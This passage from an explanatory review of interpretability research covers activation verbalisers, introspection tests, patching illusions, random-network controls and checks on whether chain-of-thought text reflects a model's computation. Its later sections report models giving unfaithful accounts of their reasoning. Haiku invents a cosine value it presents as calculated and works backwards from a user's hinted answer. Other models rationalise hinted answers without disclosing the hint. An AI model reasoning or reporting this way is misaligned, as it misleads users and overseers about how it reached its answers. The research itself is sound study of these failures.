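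In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested for this problem. They call information privileged if it can be learned from a model's internals but not from its inputs and outputs. They started with six kinds of factual question from earlier studies, such as what currency a country uses. A trained verbaliser, a forerunner of the activation oracle, averaged 64% correct using activations from Llama 3.1 8B. The ordinary Llama model also averaged 64% when given only the text, so these questions can't show that a verbaliser has learned anything from the activations beyond the input.

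They then trained a separate model to recover the input text from the activations and had Llama answer from the recovered text. This did about as well as the verbaliser on most of the questions. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) notes that the same shortcut makes activation oracles hard to evaluate.

For a stricter test, Li and colleagues invented people and trained the target model, but not the verbaliser, on their biographies. The prompts didn't contain the answers, so the verbaliser would have to get them from the activations. When the biographies followed national stereotypes, it named the person's country 72% of the time. When the team shuffled the facts so that names no longer gave clues, it did so 3% of the time. With invented countries, foods and games, it scored zero in every category.

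They also reversed the test by teaching the invented facts to the verbaliser instead of the target. The verbaliser gave the invented answer between 12% and 45% of the time, depending on the category, although the target had never been taught it. Some of these may have been lucky guesses, since each category had at most ten possible answers, but the verbaliser was evidently also repeating what it had been taught itself.

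Later methods have done better. Karvonen and colleagues recreated the shuffled version, and their oracles scored about 14% on open models and 35% on Claude Haiku 3.5, compared with about 5% for untrained open models. A person's name may not bring every stored fact into the activation, so the low scores don't necessarily mean that the oracles read activations badly.

Bazzani and Mossing found another kind of hidden information when they prompted Qwen3-8B to guess a writer's native language, a blogger's age group or the period of a book. With almost every phrasing of the question, Qwen did better with NLA descriptions of its own activations than with the text. Claude Opus 4.8 did better still from the text alone, so the text did contain the clues. The descriptions seem to have brought out information that was present in Qwen's activations but missing from its answers about the text.

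### Asking the model itself

A researcher can also ask the first model directly what is happening inside it, without using a second model. The reply may be no more faithful than Haiku's account of how it added 36 and 59. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, first published in October 2025, Lindsey (2026) addressed this problem by inserting a known concept into the model and asking whether it noticed anything.

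Lindsey derived a direction for "dust" from the model's activation for the prompt "Tell me about dust". Lindsey then told the model that researchers could inject thoughts and asked whether it detected one, while adding the "dust" direction to its residual stream. An answer counted as a success only if the model said yes, named the concept, and reported the injection before mentioning the word. If the word came first, the model might have written "dust" because of the injection and then inferred the injection from its own text.

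Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time at the best layer and injection strength. It never reported an injection in 100 trials without one. The injections didn't make it say yes more often to unrelated questions, so a general tendency to agree can't explain the result.

Lindsey sets four conditions for calling a model's report of its internal state introspective. The report has to be accurate, and it has to change if the internal state changes. The state has to affect the report internally, rather than through text the model has already written. Finally, the model has to represent the fact that it has the thought, rather than just being more likely to produce a certain word. The experiment provides evidence that reports can meet the first three conditions, but only indirect evidence for the fourth.

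Most trials failed. In one where the injected concept was "ocean", the model denied detecting anything and then added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." Successful answers also contained claims that nobody could check, such as that the thought felt "overly intense". When Lindsey injected random directions at high strength, Opus reported a thought in 9 of 100 trials and named words with no discernible pattern. In those 9 trials, it may have correctly detected a disturbance but made up its content.

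Another experiment changed what the model said about its own intentions. Lindsey put the word "bread" into Opus's reply where it made no sense, and Opus then said the word was an accident. But when he also injected the "bread" direction into activations from before that reply, Opus accepted the word as intentional. Its answer therefore depended partly on its earlier internal state, but Opus was still wrong to call the word intentional, because Lindsey had written it.

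Researchers can score these experiments because they chose the concept themselves. Someone who asks a model how it got from Lima to "sol" hasn't planted a concept, so they need another way to check whether the reply is true.

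## Checking that an explanation is true of the model

Investigators can test an explanation without planting the answer, whether the explanation came from the model's own reply, a lens, a set of labelled features or an attribution graph. There are five checks, each aimed at a different mistake:

1. Change the proposed cause. If the answer stays the same, the model may contain the information without using it.
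2. Test whether the cause is necessary and sufficient. One contributing part can look like the whole mechanism.
3. Repeat the analysis on a random or untrained network. If it works just as well there, the result doesn't reflect anything the model learned.
4. Predict new cases. An explanation may fit only the examples that produced it.
5. Confirm the result with an independent method, in case the first tool created it.

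### Changing the proposed cause

The standard way to change a proposed cause is activation patching. In the Lima example, the researcher copies an activation from the Tokyo run (the source) into the Lima run (the base) and checks whether the answer changes from "sol" to "yen".

A whole component usually carries many kinds of information, so researchers often patch along a single direction $v$ of length 1:

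$$h_{\text{new}} = h_{\text{base}} + (v \cdot h_{\text{source}} - v \cdot h_{\text{base}})\,v$$

This changes how far the base activation points along $v$ to match the source and leaves the rest alone.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, use a tiny network to show how this can go wrong. For an input $x$, its three hidden units hold $(x, 0, x)$. The output is 0 times the first unit, plus 2 times the second, plus 1 times the third, so it always equals $x$. Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5:

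| What the researcher patches | New activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| First unit | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second unit | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third unit | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| An equal mixture of the first and second units | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The first three rows are accurate. The first unit holds the input, but nothing uses it. The second could affect the output but is always zero. The third carries the input to the output.

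The last row is misleading because patching along the mixture changes the output to 5 even though the network doesn't keep its input there. The first unit supplies the difference between the two runs, and the second turns that difference into an effect on the output. In a normal run the second unit is always zero, so the two units never work together this way. No ordinary input produces the activation (3, 2, 1), which makes it off-distribution, and the network's response to it may reveal little about how the network usually works.

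Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion and found an example in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. In each prompt, two people such as Mary and John go to a store, and then John gives something to someone. The model has to complete the sentence with "Mary", the name that has appeared only once. Earlier work had found that attention heads pass on the position of the repeated name, and that the MLP in layer 8 contributes very little.

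The team nevertheless searched that MLP for a direction that would make the model prefer the wrong name. Patching along the direction they found reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7% on average, although patching the entire MLP slightly increased it. When they removed the part of the direction that the MLP's output weights ignore, the reduction fell to 13.5%. Patching along a direction in the residual stream, which carries the real signal, reduced the preference by 140.7%, enough to reverse it, and by 127.5% after a similar removal.

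Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that this check can also reject a correct answer. In the tiny network, the third unit carries the input, but if a researcher removes the part of its direction that the output weights ignore, patching along the rest produces 1.8 instead of 5. They regard such cases as facts about how networks spread information across units. They also note that the GPT-2 direction changed the model's answer only 4.2% of the time, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a large shift in preference still matters, because several components contribute to the signal and three similar shifts would change the answer.

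The comparison with the whole MLP is harder to dismiss than the check on the direction. If replacing part of a component has a large effect and replacing all of it has none, the partial replacement may have created a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. A direction found by searching for an effect on the output therefore needs evidence beyond that effect.

### Testing necessity and sufficiency

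A part is necessary if the behaviour fails without it, and sufficient if the behaviour remains when the researcher removes everything else. Backup parts complicate both tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example, a network that copies its input, 0 or 1, to two units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1.

Suppose two units, A and B, both carry the input. Deleting either one changes nothing, because the other still carries it, so a researcher who deletes one unit at a time would conclude that neither matters. The sufficiency test gives the opposite result, since either unit alone reproduces the behaviour perfectly. Preferring the smallest explanation doesn't help, because the explanation using A is the same size as the one using B.

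In another intervention, the researcher gives the network a 0 and forces A to 1, and the output becomes 1. If the network used only B, the output would have been 0. Forcing B to 1 rules out the explanation that the network uses only A, so the only explanation left is that it uses both.

Real language models have backups too. Makelov and colleagues cite 2023 work by McGrath and colleagues, who found later components that are normally inactive but take over when a researcher deletes an earlier one (the "hydra effect"). So the model may use a part in normal runs even if deleting that part has no effect. Deleting suspected backups together can reveal this, but the researcher has to find them first.

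Deletion can also make an activation look more important than it is. Setting it to zero may damage later computation simply because the model never encounters a zero there. Replacing it with an average value or one from another prompt usually disrupts the model less, but can still create combinations that never occur naturally, like (3, 2, 1) in the tiny network.

Even a part that passes the necessity test may not do what its label suggests. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording (2017) applied neuroscience methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502, a simple processor that engineers fully understand. They ran three video games on it, including *Donkey Kong*, and disabled its 3,510 transistors one at a time. Some transistors were essential for only one of the games. Calling one of these a "Donkey Kong transistor" would be misleading, because they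 perform basic operations, such as helping to add two numbers, that the game happened to need.

The study is a warning for anyone who labels a neuron after the task that fails without it. The warning applies to neural networks even though they learn their structure, whereas engineers design a processor in modules. Neural networks also have more redundancy, which makes deletion results harder to interpret. But deletion is a crude intervention, and a researcher who instead set the inputs to the processor's adder and recorded its outputs could discover that it adds.

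In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) cite Jonas and Kording among the writers who doubt that complete access to a brain would be enough to explain it. Geiger et al. argue that researchers also need a higher-level description, such as an algorithm, and a precise account of how the physical system carries it out.

### Comparing with a random network

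The title of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* refers to a 2009 neuroscience experiment. Researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis of the time found brain activity that seemed to respond to the photographs. The scanner had taken so many measurements that some matched the photographs by chance, and the analysis hadn't corrected for this.

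An interpretability researcher can run a similar control by resetting a network's weights to random values and repeating the entire analysis. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns this into a statistical test. The researcher makes $B$ random versions of the network, scores the explanation that the method finds for each one, and calculates

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \text{number of random networks that score at least as well}}{B + 1}$$

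If 4 of 100 random networks do as well as the trained one, $\hat{p}$ is 5/101, or about 0.05. A low value means random networks rarely match the trained one.

The paper tries this on probes that predict whether a film review is positive from the activations of BERT, an older language model. Probes on every layer did better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on random versions of BERT. A random network can pass on information about which words a review contains, and a word like "awful" is a strong clue by itself. In a test on parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers beat those on the random networks.

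Some results hold up under the control. Another probe predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. Using the word embeddings alone, it explained about 45% of the variation, and this fell to about 38% when the embeddings were passed through random layers. The trained model's last layers did clearly better than the random ones, so training had added some geographical structure, though much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

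Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran the same kind of control on sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They used open language models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. A language model described each feature, and the team measured how well a language model could use the description to recognise text that activated the feature. In many settings, features from random networks scored about as well as features from trained ones. The scores fell to near chance only when the team replaced each token's embedding with fresh noise every time the token appeared.

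But the features from random networks tended to respond to one token or a few, while those from trained networks became less tied to particular tokens in later layers. A feature that responds only to the word "Peru" is easy to describe, so it gets a high score even if the network has learned nothing about Peru. Heap and colleagues also found a larger gap between trained and random networks in their smaller models, and they cite earlier studies of one-layer models and chess models in which trained networks did clearly better. Their result is therefore a reason not to use the average score as evidence, but it doesn't show that the features of trained models are meaningless.

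Korznikov and colleagues kept the language model as it was and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. These restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 on a test of editing the model's behaviour, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for fully trained ones. One version still left its features plenty of room to learn. They had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting directions, where 1 means identical, but this allows a feature to have a similarity of up to 0.6 with a concept unrelated to its starting direction.

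In another experiment, the team avoided this problem by making artificial activations from 3,200 directions they had chosen, so they knew what an autoencoder should find. Some directions were much more common than others. The team trained four types of autoencoder on these activations, and all four explained about 71% of the variance. Three found only 7–9% of the directions, mainly the most common ones, and the fourth found 43%. When every direction was equally common, the fourth type found 99.9%. An autoencoder can therefore find nearly all the directions under favourable conditions, but a good reconstruction doesn't show that it has found them.

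Passing a random-network control shows only that training affected the result, so the explanation could still misdescribe what the network learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls the control a low bar and exempts exploratory work from it, because such work is meant to produce hypotheses rather than test them.

### Predicting new cases

Several explanations of the same model can pass all the checks described so far. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks on simple logical functions, keeping them small enough to list every candidate explanation. Many different circuits reproduced the same network's behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. When the team started from algorithms instead of circuits, several algorithms matched the same network, and one algorithm could match different parts of it.

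The example with units A and B shows that we can rule out candidate explanations by finding an intervention for which they predict different results. But that example has only two hidden units. In a large model, backups may be active only in some contexts, and nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidates. If several remain, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all of them instead of picking one.

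Causal abstraction is the most developed theory of what it means for a network to carry out an algorithm. In a typical test, the researcher first writes the proposed explanation as a short algorithm. To complete "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to", the algorithm might find the repeated name and then output the other one. Its intermediate variable is whether the repeated name came first or second in the original pair.

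The researcher then needs a map, $\phi$, that translates an activation into new coordinates. Some of these coordinates, $s$, stand for the algorithm's variable, and the others, $r$, hold everything else. The test takes a base prompt and a source prompt and swaps in the variable from the source:

$$h_{\text{new}} = \phi^{-1}(s_{\text{source}},\, r_{\text{base}})$$

Suppose the base prompt introduces Juana and then Kristi, and repeats Kristi, so the answer is "Juana". The source prompt repeats its first name instead. After the swap, the algorithm treats Juana as the repeated name and outputs "Kristi". If the network's answer also changes from "Juana" to "Kristi", the network and the algorithm agree on this pair of prompts. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of pairs on which they agree.

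The weak point is the map, because researchers usually train it to make the network and the algorithm agree. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the map can be any reversible function, it can make a network match any algorithm that solves the same task. The proof makes five assumptions:

- the possible inputs are countable, as text is
- every layer keeps enough information to identify the input
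- at every layer, some activation leads to each possible output
- the network has enough parts, in the right order, to match the algorithm's steps
- the network solves the task

Given these assumptions, the activation identifies the whole prompt, so a flexible enough map can compute the algorithm's answer after a swap and output an activation that makes the network give that answer. The result is then counted as evidence that the network implements the algorithm, even though the map did the computation.

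The team also showed that this can happen in practice, even in networks that can't do the task. They used flexible maps to match the algorithm for the name task to Pythia models with random weights, and reached 100% accuracy on held-out prompts. The largest model they tested began to learn the task at around training step 3,000, but the most flexible map gave nearly perfect results at every stage, including before training started. Linear maps, which can only rotate or reflect the activations, approached 100% accuracy only in the fully trained model.

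Linear maps are therefore safer, but some models represent information in non-linear ways that linear maps would miss. Linear maps can also give false results. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes an imaginary language model with an added neuron that records whether a sentence is about a man or a woman but isn't connected to anything later. Another direction in the same layer controls whether the next verb is "is" or "are". Patching along a mixture of the two can make it look as if changing a man to a woman makes the verb plural. In this invented case, giving the model an ordinary sentence about one woman exposes the error, because the model will complete it with "is".

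A false account of something the model really does is harder to spot. The team found such features in real models, on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. Unlike in the tiny network's illusion, the direction that changes the output is active in normal runs, so checking for normally inactive directions may miss these features.

Geiger and colleagues defend causal abstraction and think the question of which maps to allow is best studied together with generalisation and prediction. Philosophers faced a similar problem long before language models. If any mapping between physical states and computational states counts, it is too easy to find a computation that a physical system "carries out". Sutter, Minder and colleagues point out that their proof relies on an extreme form of overfitting, because it builds a map from perfect information about the network and its inputs. It doesn't show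 that researchers could learn such a map from limited data, or that the map would work on new inputs. The held-out prompts in their experiments had the same structure as the training prompts, so the 100% result doesn't show how far the maps generalise.

A good prediction test should therefore use new kinds of cases as well as new examples. The investigator fixes the labels, the map and the algorithm, then writes down predictions for cases that were not used to find them. For the name task, these could be sentences with three people, or with the names much further apart. The most informative cases are those where a rival explanation would lead to a different prediction. For example, Gao and colleagues correctly predicted that a long list would make their model close too few brackets. Someone who expected the model to count brackets properly would not have predicted that mistake.

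An explanation may still be right about the original cases when its prediction about a new case fails, since a model may use one method for prompts with two names and another for prompts with three. The investigator then has to narrow the claim to the cases where its predictions held.

### Confirming with an independent method: planned rhymes

Anthropic has used three methods, each on a different Claude model, to study how the models write rhyming couplets. The methods work quite differently, so they are unlikely to share every source of error. All three suggest that the model chooses a rhyme before it writes the line that ends with it.

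Lindsey and colleagues found the first evidence in their attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features for "rabbit" were active before the second line began, and inserting a different word at that point changed the ending in most of the poems they tried.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* tests Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the J-lens. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night", the model continued, "Prepared to face the coming fight." At the start of the second line, the lens already showed "fight". When the researchers swapped it for "light", the line ended with "morning light" instead.

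The change from "coming" to "morning" is the best evidence of planning in this example. If the swap had only made the model more likely to write "light", the model could have kept "coming" and changed the last word. But the swap also changed an earlier word to suit the new ending. This is hard to explain unless the model uses the planned rhyme while it writes the rest of the line.

As a third piece of evidence, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited a natural language autoencoder's description of the "rabbit" couplet in Claude Opus 4.6, changing rabbit to mouse. When the change was strong enough, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit" and most often ended it with "mouse" or "house". The edit worked only about half the time, and some outputs were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

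The new endings are the stronger evidence because they match the edit. Stopping the model from writing "rabbit" is weak evidence by itself, since a strong enough disturbance might disrupt any plan. The team suggests that the failures may have occurred because the plan matters most at a different layer from the one they changed, because it is spread over several tokens, or because the autoencoder reconstructed it imperfectly. Any of these would leave part of the original plan in place. The failures could also mean that the description captured only part of the plan, and this experiment can't rule that out.

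Attribution graphs find the plan using features learned from the model's activations, the J-lens uses average effects on later words, and the autoencoder uses English descriptions. Because these methods differ, a false description in one is unlikely to produce the same pattern in the other two. But the three studies come from overlapping teams at one company, and all of the teams interpret their results as planning.

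Each method was used on a different model, so their agreement supports the general claim that these Claude models plan rhymes, but not a detailed account of how any one of them does it. Running all three methods on the same model and poem would test whether they also agree on where the plan is and when the model uses it. The rhyme test in Nanda's replication failed on Qwen, an open model from another company, so models outside the Claude family may not plan rhymes in the same way.

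## Comparing the computation with the written reasoning

Suppose a model answers the Lima question after writing "Lima is the capital of Peru. Peru's currency is the sol." An investigator can compare this text with the activations behind every word, since both come from the same run. For instance, the model could have worked out "sol" while reading the question, then written an accurate explanation that had no effect on the answer.

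For a full comparison, the investigator would:

1. choose a step in the text that should have a counterpart in the activations, such as "Peru"
2. find out when that step and the final answer become readable in the activations, and when each appears in the text
3. change the step in the text and in the activations separately, and see which change alters the answer

If the answer stays "sol" after "Japan" replaces "Peru" in the written reasoning, and "sol" was readable in the model's computation from the start, the written reasoning was probably a commentary on an answer the model already had.

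### Three calculations by Claude 3.5 Haiku

In 2025 Anthropic drew attribution graphs for calculations that Haiku wrote out step by step. When asked to calculate 5 × √0.64, rounded down to a whole number, Haiku wrote that the square root was 0.8. The graph contained features for taking the square root of 64, so Haiku had performed the step it described.

When the problem was 5 × cos(23423), Haiku had no easy way to find the cosine. It wrote a value as if it had calculated it, but the graph showed no sign of a calculation.

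When the user said they had worked the same problem out by hand and got 4, Haiku instead wrote that the cosine was 0.8, which leads to 4. With the angle in radians, the cosine is about 0.755 and the right answer is 3. In the graph, the 0.8 came from the user's 4 and the multiplication by 5 that was still to come, so Haiku had worked backwards from the hint. A reader commenting on Anthropic's post compared this to the planned rhymes.

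The evidence for working backwards is stronger than the evidence for invention because it rests on connections that appear in the attribution graph. Invention is inferred from missing connections, and attribution graphs leave out a lot, so those connections may exist in the model. Three prompts are also too few to show how often a model does any of these things.

### When the answer becomes readable

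In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared the written reasoning of two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, with the models' activations on hundreds of multiple-choice questions. They cut off each chain of thought at many points and tried to predict the model's final answer, A to D, in three ways. A probe predicted the answer from the activations up to the cutoff. In forced answering, the model had to pick a letter immediately. A monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read only the text up to the cutoff and reported which answer the model had committed to, if any.

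Ordinary probes, which read the activation at a single token, did little better than chance. The successful probes combined the activations from all positions and learned how much weight to give each one.

On MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU whose questions mostly require recall, the probe and forced answering were accurate almost from the start, and the monitor caught up later. On the graduate-level science questions of GPQA-Diamond, all three started low and improved at similar rates. Boppana and colleagues compared how fast the probe's and the monitor's accuracy rose. For R1, the average difference between the two rates was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and only 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227, a much weaker contrast between the benchmarks.

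Some researchers call text "performative" if the model keeps deliberating in writing when it is already confident internally. Asked what the term "New World Order" meant, R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term, then went through all four options three times. The probe had assigned the eventual answer a probability of more than 90% since the end of the prompt.

But an answer that is readable early can still change, as another example from the paper shows. The task was to work out what a line of Python would print. The probe's top prediction was B at first, and its confidence rose to 90% as R1 went through the options. At step 38 R1's reasoning moved on to the difference between Python 2 and Python 3, and both the text and the probe's prediction changed to a different answer. Anyone who had stopped the run shortly before that would have thought B was R1's final choice.

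An experiment on saving computation gives a rough idea of how often the later text matters. On MMLU-Redux, stopping R1 as soon as the probe was 95% confident and using the probe's answer kept 97% of R1's accuracy and saved 68% of the tokens. On GPQA-Diamond, stopping at 80% confidence also kept 97% of the accuracy and saved half the tokens. So a good deal of the text was dispensable even on the harder GPQA-Diamond questions, though some of it still mattered on the easier MMLU-Redux ones. As with any probe, this doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe detects.

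The monitor's delay also has an innocent explanation in some cases, which is that the written reasoning gives the answer last. A person writing out a proof does the same with the conclusion, even if they knew it beforehand, and this doesn't make anything in the proof false.

Boppana and colleagues also looked at steps where R1 backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden realisation. Their abstract says such steps occur "almost exclusively" in responses where the probe's confidence shifts a lot, but the detailed figures show a weaker pattern. These steps made up 2.0% of the text when the probe stayed above 90% confidence throughout, and 4.5% otherwise. The timing was also inconsistent. On MMLU-Redux, R1's reconsiderations tended to follow shifts in the probe, while GPT-OSS's changes of direction tended to come before them.

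### Detecting a justification for a hinted answer

Haiku's backwards calculation is an example of motivated reasoning, in which a model writes a justification for an answer it got from somewhere else. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) trained probes to detect motivated reasoning in three small open models (Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B). They planted hints in multiple-choice questions and filtered out responses that mentioned the hints.

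Cases where the model gives the hinted answer are difficult because it may have followed the hint or may have chosen that answer without it. Mirtaheri and Belkin distinguished the two by running the same question without the hint. A probe on the activation at the end of the chain of thought separated the two groups better than GPT-5 nano, a monitor that read the whole text, though the advantage was small for Llama. A probe on the activation just before the model began to write did about as well as the monitor.

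A harder test of the early probe included cases where the model would go on to resist the hint. The probe scored between 0.65 and 0.82, depending on the model, the questions and the kind of hint. The score is the chance that the probe ranks a randomly chosen case of motivated reasoning above a randomly chosen case without it, so guessing would score 0.5.

The early probe might predict that a hint will succeed by detecting that the model is unsure of the answer, and therefore easier to sway, rather than by detecting a plan to rationalise. Mirtaheri and Belkin acknowledge that they don't yet know whether the features their probes rely on play a causal role. GPT-5 nano is also a small model, and a more capable model might have found more in the text.

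Another of Mirtaheri and Belkin's experiments shows that information can be present in a model without the model using it. Probes at the end of the chain of thought could identify the option the hint had suggested with over 86% accuracy for Qwen and Gemma, even when the model had rejected the hint. In one setting with Qwen, accuracy was 99% at the start of the text, fell almost to chance (25%) in the middle, and rose to 95% by the end. Mirtaheri and Belkin suggest that the model returns to the hint as it approaches its answer. But they probed one token at a time, and Boppana and colleagues found that single tokens in the middle of a chain often don't carry the answer, so the hint may have been available at other positions throughout.

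### Shared concepts and shared procedures

If a model gives the same answer with and without written reasoning, it may be using the same concepts both times. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, tested this on five models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. They took the activation at the position where the model answers, once after the question alone and once after the question and a chain of thought, and ran both through the same sparse autoencoder. Features active in both runs counted as shared concepts. The team then subtracted these features from the direct run and measured how much the probability of the answer $\hat{y}$ fell:

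$$\Delta p = P(\hat{y} \mid h) - P(\hat{y} \mid h - W_d f_{\text{shared}})$$

Here $h$ is the activation, $f_{\text{shared}}$ holds the strengths of the shared features, and $W_d$ holds their directions.

The two runs generally had many concepts in common, but the amount of overlap hardly predicted the effect of deleting them. Answers with above-average overlap had a 54% chance of an above-average $\Delta p$, where 50% would mean no relationship. Deleting the same number of other active features, chosen at random, did almost nothing, so the shared features do matter to the answer. Some of the important features had no counterpart in the written reasoning.

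Wang and colleagues treat a large $\Delta p$ as evidence of a faithful chain of thought, which is hard to accept because a model that ignored its own text and answered the question again would have nearly the same features active in both runs. It would therefore get a large $\Delta p$ too. The team also used only questions on which both runs gave the same answer. They checked that the shared features don't merely encode that answer, but different procedures can still use the same concepts. For example, Haiku's single-pass method for 36 + 59 and the carrying method taught in school both involve a sum ending in 5.

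In an earlier experiment on maths word problems, Chen, Plaat and van Stein went in the other direction, copying features from a run with written reasoning into a run without it. This made the answer more likely in a model with 2.8 billion parameters but had no reliable effect in one with 70 million. So the larger model can use these features when they are copied in, but the experiment doesn't show whether it needs them when it answers on its own.

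Activations also contain information about the kind of step a model is writing. In *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought*, Jeong, Hwang and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 to sort passages of mathematical reasoning into eight kinds, such as recalling a formula, breaking a problem into parts and doing arithmetic. Probes on Qwen3-8B's activations could tell the eight kinds apart with a score of 0.937, on the same scale as Mirtaheri and Belkin's. A classifier given only the text scored 0.849, so much of this information is in the words. The labels are approximate, since GPT-5's labels matched those of the majority of human annotators on 64 of 84 passages.

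Jeong and colleagues conclude that there is a "faithful representational correspondence" between the text and the activations. But a model has to track what kind of sentence it is writing to continue it, and it could do this without performing the operation the sentence describes. Consistent with this, the probes identified the kind of step almost as well in passages with a factual or logical error as in passages without one (0.955 compared with 0.971). Such a probe could therefore classify a step as arithmetic even if the model had made up the cosine in it.

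### Training the text and the computation to agree

Hong, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Say What They Think*, looked for particular steps instead of kinds of step. For each answer, they recorded whether the text contained the step and whether a probe found it in the activations. They used three tasks:

- two-step questions such as "Who is the mother of the spouse of Hailey Bieber?", where the step is identifying Justin Bieber
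- questions with a misleading hint, where the step is relying on the hint
- two-digit multiplication, where the step is adding up the two partial products

Their score gives equal weight to answers with the step and answers without it:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{2a}{2a + m} + \frac{2d}{2d + m}\right)$$

Here $a$ is the share of answers where both the text and the probe show the step, $d$ is the share where neither does, and $m$ is the share where they disagree. Qwen3-8B's results were as follows:

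| Task | Text and probe agree | Step only in the text | Step only found by the probe | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step questions | 57.0% | 42.9% | 0.1% | 0.511 |
| Misleading hints | 80.9% | 9.0% | 10.1% | 0.586 |
| Multiplication | 68.6% | 23.6% | 7.9% | 0.590 |

Qwen's score for hints is low despite 81% agreement because it seldom relied on them, and when it did, its written reasoning usually didn't say so. Across all three models that Hong and colleagues tested, scores ranged from 0.448 to 0.759. Some disagreements come from errors in the probes, which were right only 83% to 91% of the time on new examples. If a probe fails to detect Justin Bieber, an accurate chain of thought that mentions him looks unfaithful.

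The team then trained the models to write text that agreed with the probe. The best training method for each model and task raised the score by an average of 25.5%, with little or no loss of accuracy. In multiplication, the training changed the computation. Hong and colleagues planted errors in the partial products and looked at the answers whose text and computation agreed more after training. The errors changed the output for 72.0% of these answers, up from 29.0% before training, so the models had begun to use the products they wrote down.

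On the other two tasks, the models mostly changed what they reported. On the two-step questions, for example, Qwen often stopped claiming an intermediate step the probe hadn't found. Interventions on the linking person or the hint had about the same effect before and after training.

Training a model to agree with a probe could also teach it to score well on the probe without changing anything else, so Hong and colleagues repeated the measurements with other tools. The scores still rose, but on two-step questions the gains from the most successful method were only about 27% to 62% as large with the tuned lens as with the probe. Part of the improvement may therefore be specific to the probe.

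### An intervention that changes the mechanism

To train their multiplication probe, Hong and colleagues needed examples of models using their partial products, so they planted an error in a product and checked whether the final sum reflected it. This method assumes that a model treats a wrong number the same way as a right one. *Schrödinger's CoT* (Kang, Musker and colleagues, 2026), a Brown University study, found that this assumption can fail.

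Researchers had GPT-OSS-20B add three-digit numbers in a fixed format. For 111 + 435, it wrote 111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541 and 541 + 5 = 546. They then altered a number, for example changing 511 + 30 to 611 + 30, and checked whether the model continued with 641. On average, its output followed the altered number only 39.3% of the time. Even at the last step, where it only had to copy the final sum, it gave the original answer about half the time.

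One explanation is that the model never relied on its written steps. Another is that it normally does rely on them but looks elsewhere when a number seems wrong. To tell these apart, Kang and colleagues recorded the attention weights from undisturbed runs on other sums and forced the model to use them while it read the altered text. They tried this on the second addition:

| Attention weights | Output followed the altered number |
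|---|---|
| Free to change | 21.1% |
| Frozen, from undisturbed runs | 73.3% |
| Frozen, from runs with an altered number | 14.7% |

The last row shows that freezing attention alone does not make the model follow the error. The model seems to shift its attention away from a suspicious number, which would make the usual test underestimate how much the model relies on that step in an ordinary run. Results from altering the number inside the network support this. The model mostly followed changes made between about layers 5 and 19 but mostly did not follow changes made in earlier layers, perhaps because it still had enough layers left to detect the change and adjust.

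The effect was weaker at most of the other steps, and the task was simple. Frozen attention is also an artificial condition, so 73.3% doesn't measure ordinary reliance. But the finding casts doubt on any test that plants errors, including the one behind Hong and colleagues' labels. Some of the answers they classed as recalled from memory may have come from models that used their partial products until one of those products was wrong.

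The results were similar when the model continued freely. In 60 hand-labelled continuations, it explicitly corrected the error 73.3% of the time and carried it through to a wrong answer 3.3% of the time. In the rest, it reached the right answer without stating that there had been a mistake. For example, given a false start to 252 + 175, it wrote "252 + 500 - 325", which makes the planted 500 look intentional.

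### How much depends on difficulty

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, planted errors in the written reasoning of Gemma 2 9B on three sets of questions. They used only questions that the model had originally answered correctly, and counted how often the error led to a wrong answer:

| Questions | Accuracy without errors | Planted error led to a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths problems) | 86.5% | 3.9% |
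| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning) | 57.9% | 40.9% |

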